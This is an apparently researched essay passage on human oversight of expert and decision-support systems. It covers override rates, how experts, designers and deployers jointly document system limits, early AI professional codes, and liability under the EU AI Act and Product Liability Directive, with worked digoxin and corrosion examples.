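An organisation should answer these questions separately for each kind of output, because a program may approve claims automatically but send refusals to an official. Several of the questions draw on the NSW Ombudsman's list of signs that a person is actively involved.

1. What happens to a case if nobody does anything? If the output takes effect, the system is autonomous for that kind of case.
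2. Who has the legal power to make the decision, and does the law allow a program to make it?
3. Does the decision require someone to weigh factors or judge whether the evidence is good enough? If so, at what stage does a person do this?
4. Can that person see the source material, obtain facts that the program did not use, and change the result?
5. How long does the person actually spend on each case, and how long does a proper review take?
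6. How often does the final result differ from the output, and how often do people reach a different result when they can't see the output?
7. What has happened to people who overruled the system, including those who turned out to be wrong?

If the person lacks the authority, information or time to refuse a recommendation, the organisation should treat the system as autonomous even though somebody signs each decision. This applies even if the supplier calls the system advisory or it passes a legal test such as the FDA's test of independent review. If the person has all three but follows the output in nearly every case, the comparison in question 6 matters. The person is still making the decisions if they would have reached the same answers without the output, but the program is making many of them if the person's answers change substantially after seeing it.

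Organisations may want to use the override rate alone because software can record it with almost no effort. These two invented agencies have the same rate.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 18 | 18 |
| Good recommendations overruled | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 2 | 182 |

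Agency A has a good program and alert staff. Agency B has a poor program, and its staff let nine out of ten errors through. Nobody could tell them apart without independently checking some accepted recommendations or planting known errors.

A high rate of refusal shows that people can and do reject recommendations, but not that their refusals improve anything. Some of the changes that DEC's reviewer made to R1's configurations, for example, may have been matters of taste. Managers can also distort the rate. If they require staff to overrule at least 5 per cent of recommendations, staff will overrule some just to meet the target. If they require a page of justification for each refusal, staff will overrule very few.

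A recommendation can become a decision without anyone altering the program. Dividing annual income by 26 was a reasonable way to select cases while officers still investigated them, but the same calculation produced debts once the officers stopped. An organisation should therefore reassess whether its system's recommendations count as decisions whenever it cuts the number of reviewers, takes on many more cases or changes what happens when nobody responds.

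## Who must state the limits and who answers for errors

A supplier cannot see that a hospital has halved the number of people who review the recommendations of the supplier's program, and the hospital cannot tell which kinds of patient the supplier left out of its tests. The specialist whose knowledge went into the program knows things that neither of them does. A statement of limits written by only one of the three will lack what the other two know. After an accident, each may also be able to blame another for not sharing what it knew.

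### What each party knows

A domain expert knows which cases she would pass to somebody else, though she may never have put this into words. Andrew Basden, who built expert systems at the British chemicals company ICI in the 1980s, gives an example in a lecture, *Some Wisdom About Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). Two corrosion specialists gave him advice that seemed contradictory. When he asked why, he found that one worked above 300 °C and the other below it, where the chemistry is very different. Neither had thought to mention the temperature. If Basden had interviewed only one of them, his program would have had an unstated limit at 300 °C, and test cases from that specialist's files would not have revealed it.

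The designer knows what went into the program and which tests it passed. She can usually see which rules fired, even if the software doesn't show them to the user. She also knows how the program handles a missing reading, which the expert has no reason to think about.

The organisation that uses an expert system knows which cases arrive, what its staff type in, and who checks the result. SYSLAG, ICI's program for choosing pipe insulation, contained mostly temperatures, thicknesses and physical properties. But the specialist who built it also knew that people lean ladders against insulated pipes and stand on them to reach higher, so he included the need for an extra-strong covering. He worked for ICI, which used the program; an outside supplier would probably have had to learn about the ladders from a customer.

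A working party of Britain's Council for Science and Society listed the ways expert systems fail. Tebbutt (1989) summarises the list for computer dealers in *Expert systems present a moral maze*. He doesn't say who should look out for each failure, so the right-hand column here is only a suggestion.

| What goes wrong | Who is best placed to notice |
|---|---|
| The information in the system is wrong | The domain expert |
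| The rules for processing it are unreliable | The designer, using cases that the expert has judged |
| A term means something different to the user | The using organisation |
| The program goes awry on an unexpected input | The designer, if the using organisation reports what people enter |
| People affected by the conclusions don't share the values behind them | The using organisation and the people affected |

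Basden met the last problem while building Wheat Counsellor, which advised farmers on which pesticides to use and when to spray. He knew that many farmers wanted to use fewer chemicals, so he asked his experts what they would advise those farmers. The experts were reluctant at first, but they had the knowledge. ICI made farm chemicals and had little commercial reason to ask. Without Basden's question, a farmer who wanted to spray less would have received a schedule written for farmers who didn't, and the program would not have indicated this.

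### Why the expert's own account is not enough

The most experienced specialist may not write the best list of limits, because people are often poor at describing how they reach a judgement, and experience doesn't necessarily help. In *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman (1972) asked stockbrokers how much weight they gave to different facts about a company, and compared the answers with the weights that best fitted their actual judgements. The longer a broker had been in the business, the less accurate his account tended to be. The study was small and looked at a different profession, but its result is consistent with the case of the pathologist in Whitley's thesis who seemed to think of his reasons after making the diagnosis.

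A skilled interviewer can recover some of what an expert leaves out. In *Why Multiple Aspects are Crucial in AI*, Basden recommends asking "Why?" and "When not?", which can remind experts of things they learned decades ago. These questions don't work for skills of hand and eye. He also advises designers to investigate disagreements between experts instead of averaging their answers. An average of the two corrosion specialists' advice might have been wrong at every temperature.

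The notation a designer uses to write the rules also affects what gets recorded. SYSLAG calculated the probability that mineral wool would be acceptable as insulation. The designer gave each factor two multipliers for the odds, one for when the factor was present and one for when it was absent. If the odds started at 1 to 1, a need for thermal resistance (multiplier 1.6) and vibration (0.2) changed them to 0.32, or a probability of about 24 per cent. Without the vibration, the probability would have been about 62 per cent. If the temperature was unsuitable, the program skipped this calculation and set the probability at 0.1 per cent.

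An expert can use this notation to record how strongly vibration counts against mineral wool, but it has no obvious way to record "ask a vibration engineer". A low probability might mean that mineral wool is the wrong material, or that the expert doesn't know this kind of plant. The designer could create a separate item for referrals, but would have to think of it first. Designers may not have chosen the notation themselves. Basden had hoped to develop a better one, but ICI told him to use its existing one, despite its flaws, and to look for applications around the company.

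### A joint procedure

The three parties can produce the statement together as follows.

1. The domain expert lists the cases she would refer to someone else and names the kind of specialist who should take each one. The designer prompts her with "When would you not do this?"
2. A second expert makes a separate list without seeing the first.
3. The designer writes test cases on both sides of each boundary, runs them, and records whether the program declines, warns or simply answers.
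4. The relevant specialist judges the answers. Where they are poor, the designer adds an exclusion and, if possible, an input check. Where nobody can supply cases, the entry goes down as untested.
5. The expert and the designer both sign. The expert's signature covers the list and her judgements, and the designer's covers the version, the tests and the results.
6. The using organisation compares the statement with its own recent cases before it starts using the program. It decides who will handle the referrals and who will oversee the rest.
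7. Its staff report exceptions, and the expert and designer revise the statement.

Comparing the two experts' lists gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of case both have forgotten. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Suppose one expert lists 12 kinds of case, the other lists 10, and eight appear on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15, and the experts have named 14 between them, so about one is missing. If only four appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 30, with 12 missing. The method assumes that the experts forget independently, but two people who trained together probably overlook the same things, so the true total is likely to be higher than the estimate.

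A hypothetical expert system that advises on corrosion can show what each party contributes. Its expert works at lower temperatures and says that vessels above 300 °C should go to a colleague. The designer tests the program on 30 cases, 15 of them above 300 °C, and it gives confident advice on all 30. The colleague rejects nine of the 15 high-temperature answers, so the designer makes the program decline cases above 300 °C. A chemical company then checks the stated limit against its 400 vessels, finds that 20 run above it, and arranges for a high-temperature specialist to inspect them.

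Some months later, an inspector reports that three of the other vessels reach 340 degrees whenever the company cleans them. The register listed only their normal operating temperature, so the program had accepted them. The expert didn't know the cleaning routine, and the designer had tested only the temperatures somebody entered. The company knew about the cleaning but didn't know it mattered until it read the statement.

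An expert who must sign the list of limits may fear a lawsuit and include every case she can imagine, which would hide the useful entries among the defensive ones. Requiring a reason or a test result for each entry should discourage this. The supplier may also object that it can't describe the program's limits without giving away trade secrets. This is unconvincing for most entries, because "not above 300 °C" reveals very little about how a program reasons below that temperature. The objection is stronger if a customer wants hundreds of test cases with their answers, because a competitor might reconstruct the rules from them. An independent tester could then examine the cases in confidence and sign the results.

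### Early proposals for a professional code

The trade-secret objection was already familiar in 1985, when two British academics proposed a code of practice for companies that sold AI. Bundy and Clutterbuck, in *Raising the Standards of AI Products*, were worried about products such as expert-system shells whose advertised range far exceeded the problems they suited. Their code would have required the vendor to tell customers, unasked and as accurately as its own knowledge allowed:

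- what the product does, including its scope, limitations and reliability
- its known bugs
- the consequences of failure
- how much interaction it needs from the user, and what skill and knowledge
- what computing equipment and maintenance it needs
- any social, economic or legal implications that the vendor can assess.

An international association of AI companies would enforce the code by hearing complaints, ordering compensation and, in serious cases, expelling members. Bundy and Clutterbuck thought it impossible to define a reasonable vendor in advance, so they wanted a panel to work out the standard case by case, much as courts do. That is sensible in a new field, but requiring the customer to prove the complaint is a weakness. They defended this requirement by noting that most AI customers at the time knew something about AI, but patients and small hospitals seldom do.

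Blay Whitby, a philosopher who had worked in the Royal Air Force and in industry, was more concerned with who would write the code. In *Professionalism and AI* (1988), he warned that codes would be largely worthless unless the people working at the "sharp end" of AI produced them. His handbook on the subject appeared the same year. In *Book Reviews*, Ennals praised it for setting out the questions a concerned professional should ask, but wanted it to work through some hard cases, including who is to blame for a defective medical expert system.

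Whitby was still arguing for more professionalism three decades later. In his 2019 talk *AI, Ethics, and Professionalism*, he insists that introducing a system is never a purely technical operation. In *Automating medicine the ethical way* (2015), he considers it unresolved whether computing professionals are responsible for mistakes that users make because of a poor interface. The pilots who accepted a bad route when the computer displayed it first are a good example. Based on that experiment, a designer who knows about the effect and ignores it deserves some of the blame.

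Professional codes now include a duty of disclosure. The code of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence requires full disclosure of a system's relevant capabilities, limitations and potential problems "to the appropriate parties". But such codes bind individual members. As Bundy and Clutterbuck noted about the computing codes of their time, the sanctions fall on the person and not on the company, though the company usually decides what goes into the manual.

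### Shared duties and the problem of blame

Basden's view of the designer's duty is the most demanding. He believes that as a knowledge engineer he is responsible not only to his employer but "to knowledge itself and to the future". In his view, developers should make the knowledge base accurate and complete. Since that is usually impossible, they should understand its gaps and design the system around them. He holds the deployer, who decides to install the system, responsible for the whole application and any harm it causes. He rejects the attitude "That's their responsibility, not mine", and wants everyone involved to accept some responsibility of every kind.

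This attitude led to the question about low-chemical farming, which it was nobody's job to ask. It is less helpful after an accident, because an injured patient doesn't know whom to sue if everyone was responsible for everything. Clarke (2019), in *Why the World Wants Controls over Artificial Intelligence*, instead assigns direct responsibility by stage, from researchers and engineers through developers and sellers to users. His scheme is clearer but does not list the domain expert separately.

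In a thought experiment in *Who will bear moral responsibility?*, a doctor follows a human specialist's advice, and the two share responsibility for the treatment. Then an expert system replaces the specialist. The doctor exercises the same judgement but now seems wholly responsible, because nobody else is actively involved. One answer is that other people are still involved indirectly, since somebody supplied the system's rules and somebody encoded them. A signed statement would at least identify these people.

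Helen Smith, an ethicist at the University of Bristol, describes in *Artificial Intelligence to Inform Clinical Decision Making* how a software company may dictate how clinicians treat its system's recommendations. The company benefits because its product gets used, while implying that the clinician must answer for any harm to a patient.

Writers on liability saw from the start that several parties could be sued. *Expert Systems: A Question of Liability?*, an article in *MIS Quarterly*, raises the issues of product liability and negligence for knowledge engineers, domain experts and users. Hyman, Johnston and Spar (1989), in *Legal liability and system safety applied to expert systems*, expected disputes over specifications, acceptance tests and maintenance as well as claims over bad advice. They wanted designers and users to learn the law and adopt safety engineers' techniques for reducing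 hazards.

| Proposal | Designer or supplier | Domain expert | User or using organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundy and Clutterbuck | Describe abilities and limits accurately | May complain about a misleading product | Bring and prove a complaint |
| Whitby | Help to write professional standards | No separate duty | Question whether AI suits the task |
| Basden | Draw out exceptions and design around gaps | Explain reasons and exceptions when asked | Answer for the application; override bad advice |
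| Hyman and colleagues | Learn the law and reduce hazards | No separate duty | Learn the law and reduce hazards |

*Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (Tobey, 2018) reports that American courts have almost universally refused to hold software engineers to the standards that apply to doctors and lawyers. The main exception is *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), in which a federal appeals court held a computer consultant to a professional standard because of its superior knowledge. Other courts have pointed out that the software industry lacks uniform training and state licensing. A skilled professional who stands between the product and the patient can also break the chain of causation to the manufacturer. A physician can therefore be liable for malpractice for following a rule, while the engineer who encoded it normally is not. Tobey expects pressure on this position to grow as software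 takes over professional work.

### When an expert system is AI in European law

The European Union has gone further than the early codes by making it a legal duty to document the limits of some systems. Article 3 of its AI Act, passed in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as recommendations or decisions. The definition covers systems whether or not they can adapt after delivery.

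Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is ambiguous about expert systems. It includes approaches that infer from encoded knowledge, as MYCIN does. But it also excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", which might seem to exclude MYCIN because people wrote all of its rules.

The European Commission's guidelines on the definition, published in February 2025, largely settle the question for classic expert systems by listing them among the approaches that count as AI. One example is an early medical system that draws conclusions about a patient from knowledge encoded by human experts. The guidelines exclude basic data processing, in which a program carries out fixed instructions without reasoning, and some simple prediction and optimisation methods. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative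 interpretation of the Act.

| Program | Probably AI under the Act? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Yes | It chains rules together to reach a diagnosis and a treatment |
| A tax adviser with an inference engine | Yes | It reasons from encoded rules about the taxpayer's facts |
| A warning that compares one potassium result with a fixed limit | No | It carries out a single fixed comparison |
| Robodebt's averaging of annual income | No | It carries out fixed arithmetic |

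The last row shows that the definition is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is. Robodebt was Australian, but a European agency could build a similar system, harm many people through simple division, and have no obligations to them under the AI Act. It would still have to comply with other laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation's rules on automated decisions. It is also unclear whether the definition covers business software in which a few dozen rules feed into one another.

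### What the provider and the deployer must do

The Act's most demanding duties apply only to high-risk AI, which falls into two groups. The first is systems for sensitive purposes that the Act lists, including many that assess people for jobs, credit or public benefits. The second, which includes many medical programs, is AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The pump adviser at the quarry is probably in neither group, so its supplier would have no duty under the Act to write a statement of limits.

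These duties were to begin in August 2026 for the listed purposes and a year later for products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until the duties begin, a European hospital that wants the information has to rely on medical-device law and its contract.

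The Act calls the supplier the provider and the using organisation the deployer. The main articles divide the work between them as follows.

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Supply instructions that give the intended purpose, the accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks (Article 13) | Take measures to use the system according to the instructions (Article 26) |
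| Oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it (Article 14) | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) |
| Input data | Specify them where appropriate (Article 13) | Make sure that any data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative (Article 26) |
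| Trouble in use | Collect and review experience after sale (Article 72) | Monitor the system, inform the provider, and suspend use if it presents a risk (Article 26) |

This is fairly close to the joint procedure, because the provider describes what it built and tested, and the deployer checks its own data and reports back. The Act assigns duties by each organisation's place in the supply chain, unlike the Australian statutes that name an official as the legal author of a program's decision.

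The provider has to obtain the domain expert's knowledge, but the expert has no duties of her own and does not have to sign or to say which cases she would refer. Like the American source attributes, Article 13 has no separate heading for untested cases, although a careful provider would include them among the foreseeable risks.

Under Article 25, a hospital also takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Entering local drug-resistance figures is unlikely to have this effect if the supplier invites hospitals to do so. A hospital that rewrites an adult program's dosing rules so that it can be used for children is much more likely to take on those duties, and should get legal advice first.

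Authorities can fine organisations that break these rules. The fine doesn't compensate the patient, who needs a claim under liability law.

### Software as a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, treats software as a product, whether it arrives on a disk or runs on the supplier's own computers. It covers AI and ordinary programs alike, so the argument over recital 12 doesn't matter here. The manufacturer is liable for damage from a defect even if it wasn't careless, and it can't exclude this liability by contract. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

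The Directive doesn't cover mere information, which matters because expert systems often replace reference books. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The Court was applying the old directive, but the new one also excludes information as such. If a commercial expert system gave the same advice, the claimant could argue that the software was defective. The supplier might reply that the fault was in the medical content, not the program. That reply looks weak because an expert system's content determines its output.

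A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. The preamble also states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a manufacturer can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

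The Directive allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and the loss of property or data. It doesn't cover property used exclusively for work or data used for work. Someone who loses a benefit because of a wrong calculation can't claim for the money under the Directive.

The Directive's rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. A program sold before then stays under the older rules even if it harms someone in 2028. If a country misses the deadline, its residents can't normally use the Directive itself against a private company, but its courts should interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can. A hospital or supplier therefore needs to check the legislation in each country where it operates.

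### Two failures with digoxin

Suppose that the digoxin adviser with no rule about the kidneys is high-risk AI and first goes on sale in 2029, when all these rules apply. A hospital physician accepts the standard dose it recommends for a man whose kidneys are failing, and the patient suffers lasting harm.

In the first version, nobody stated the limit. Cardiologists have known for decades that the kidneys remove digoxin, so the risk was foreseeable and the supplier has probably broken Article 13. The patient has a strong claim under the Directive, because a court must presume the product defective if he shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage he suffered. The supplier has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that defence fails here because the risk was already known. It might succeed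 if the cause were a drug interaction that researchers discovered only after the injury.

The physician may also have been negligent, since she could have known about the kidneys without any program, but her negligence doesn't reduce what the supplier owes the patient. If a court sets the damages at €200,000 and considers the hospital 40 per cent to blame, the patient can still recover the full amount from the supplier. National law may then allow the supplier to recover €80,000 from the hospital. The Directive doesn't cover the domain expert unless she is also the manufacturer or one of the other businesses it names. Depending on their contract, the supplier could have a claim against her if she had signed a list of referrals and carelessly left out kidney failure.

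In the second version, the supplier did state the limit, and somebody ignored it. The result then depends on how the supplier stated it.

| What the supplier did | What happened at the hospital | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Put "not for patients with kidney failure" in the manual | Nobody passed it on to the physicians | The hospital has probably broken Article 26. The supplier may still be liable, because it could foresee this and the program gave a dose anyway. |
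| Showed the exclusion beside every dose | The physician overlooked it late in a long shift | Uncertain. The patient can argue that an input check would have prevented the harm at little cost. |
| Made the program read the latest kidney result and withhold the dose if it was poor or missing | The physician entered a false result to get a dose | The supplier has a good defence. The physician and the hospital are the main targets, under national negligence law. |

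So the supplier is safest when it builds the limit into the program, and the hospital needs to show that it told the people who had to observe the limit. Both will need records. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the supplier refuses. The tests, the signed statement and the exception reports would then show who knew about the kidneys and when.

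The quarry, however, can't use the Directive if the adviser misdiagnoses a slurry pump and the pump burns out, because the quarry is a company and used the pump only for work. It has to rely on its contract with the supplier, so it should make the statement of limits part of that contract before it pays. A worker injured when the pump bursts could still claim.
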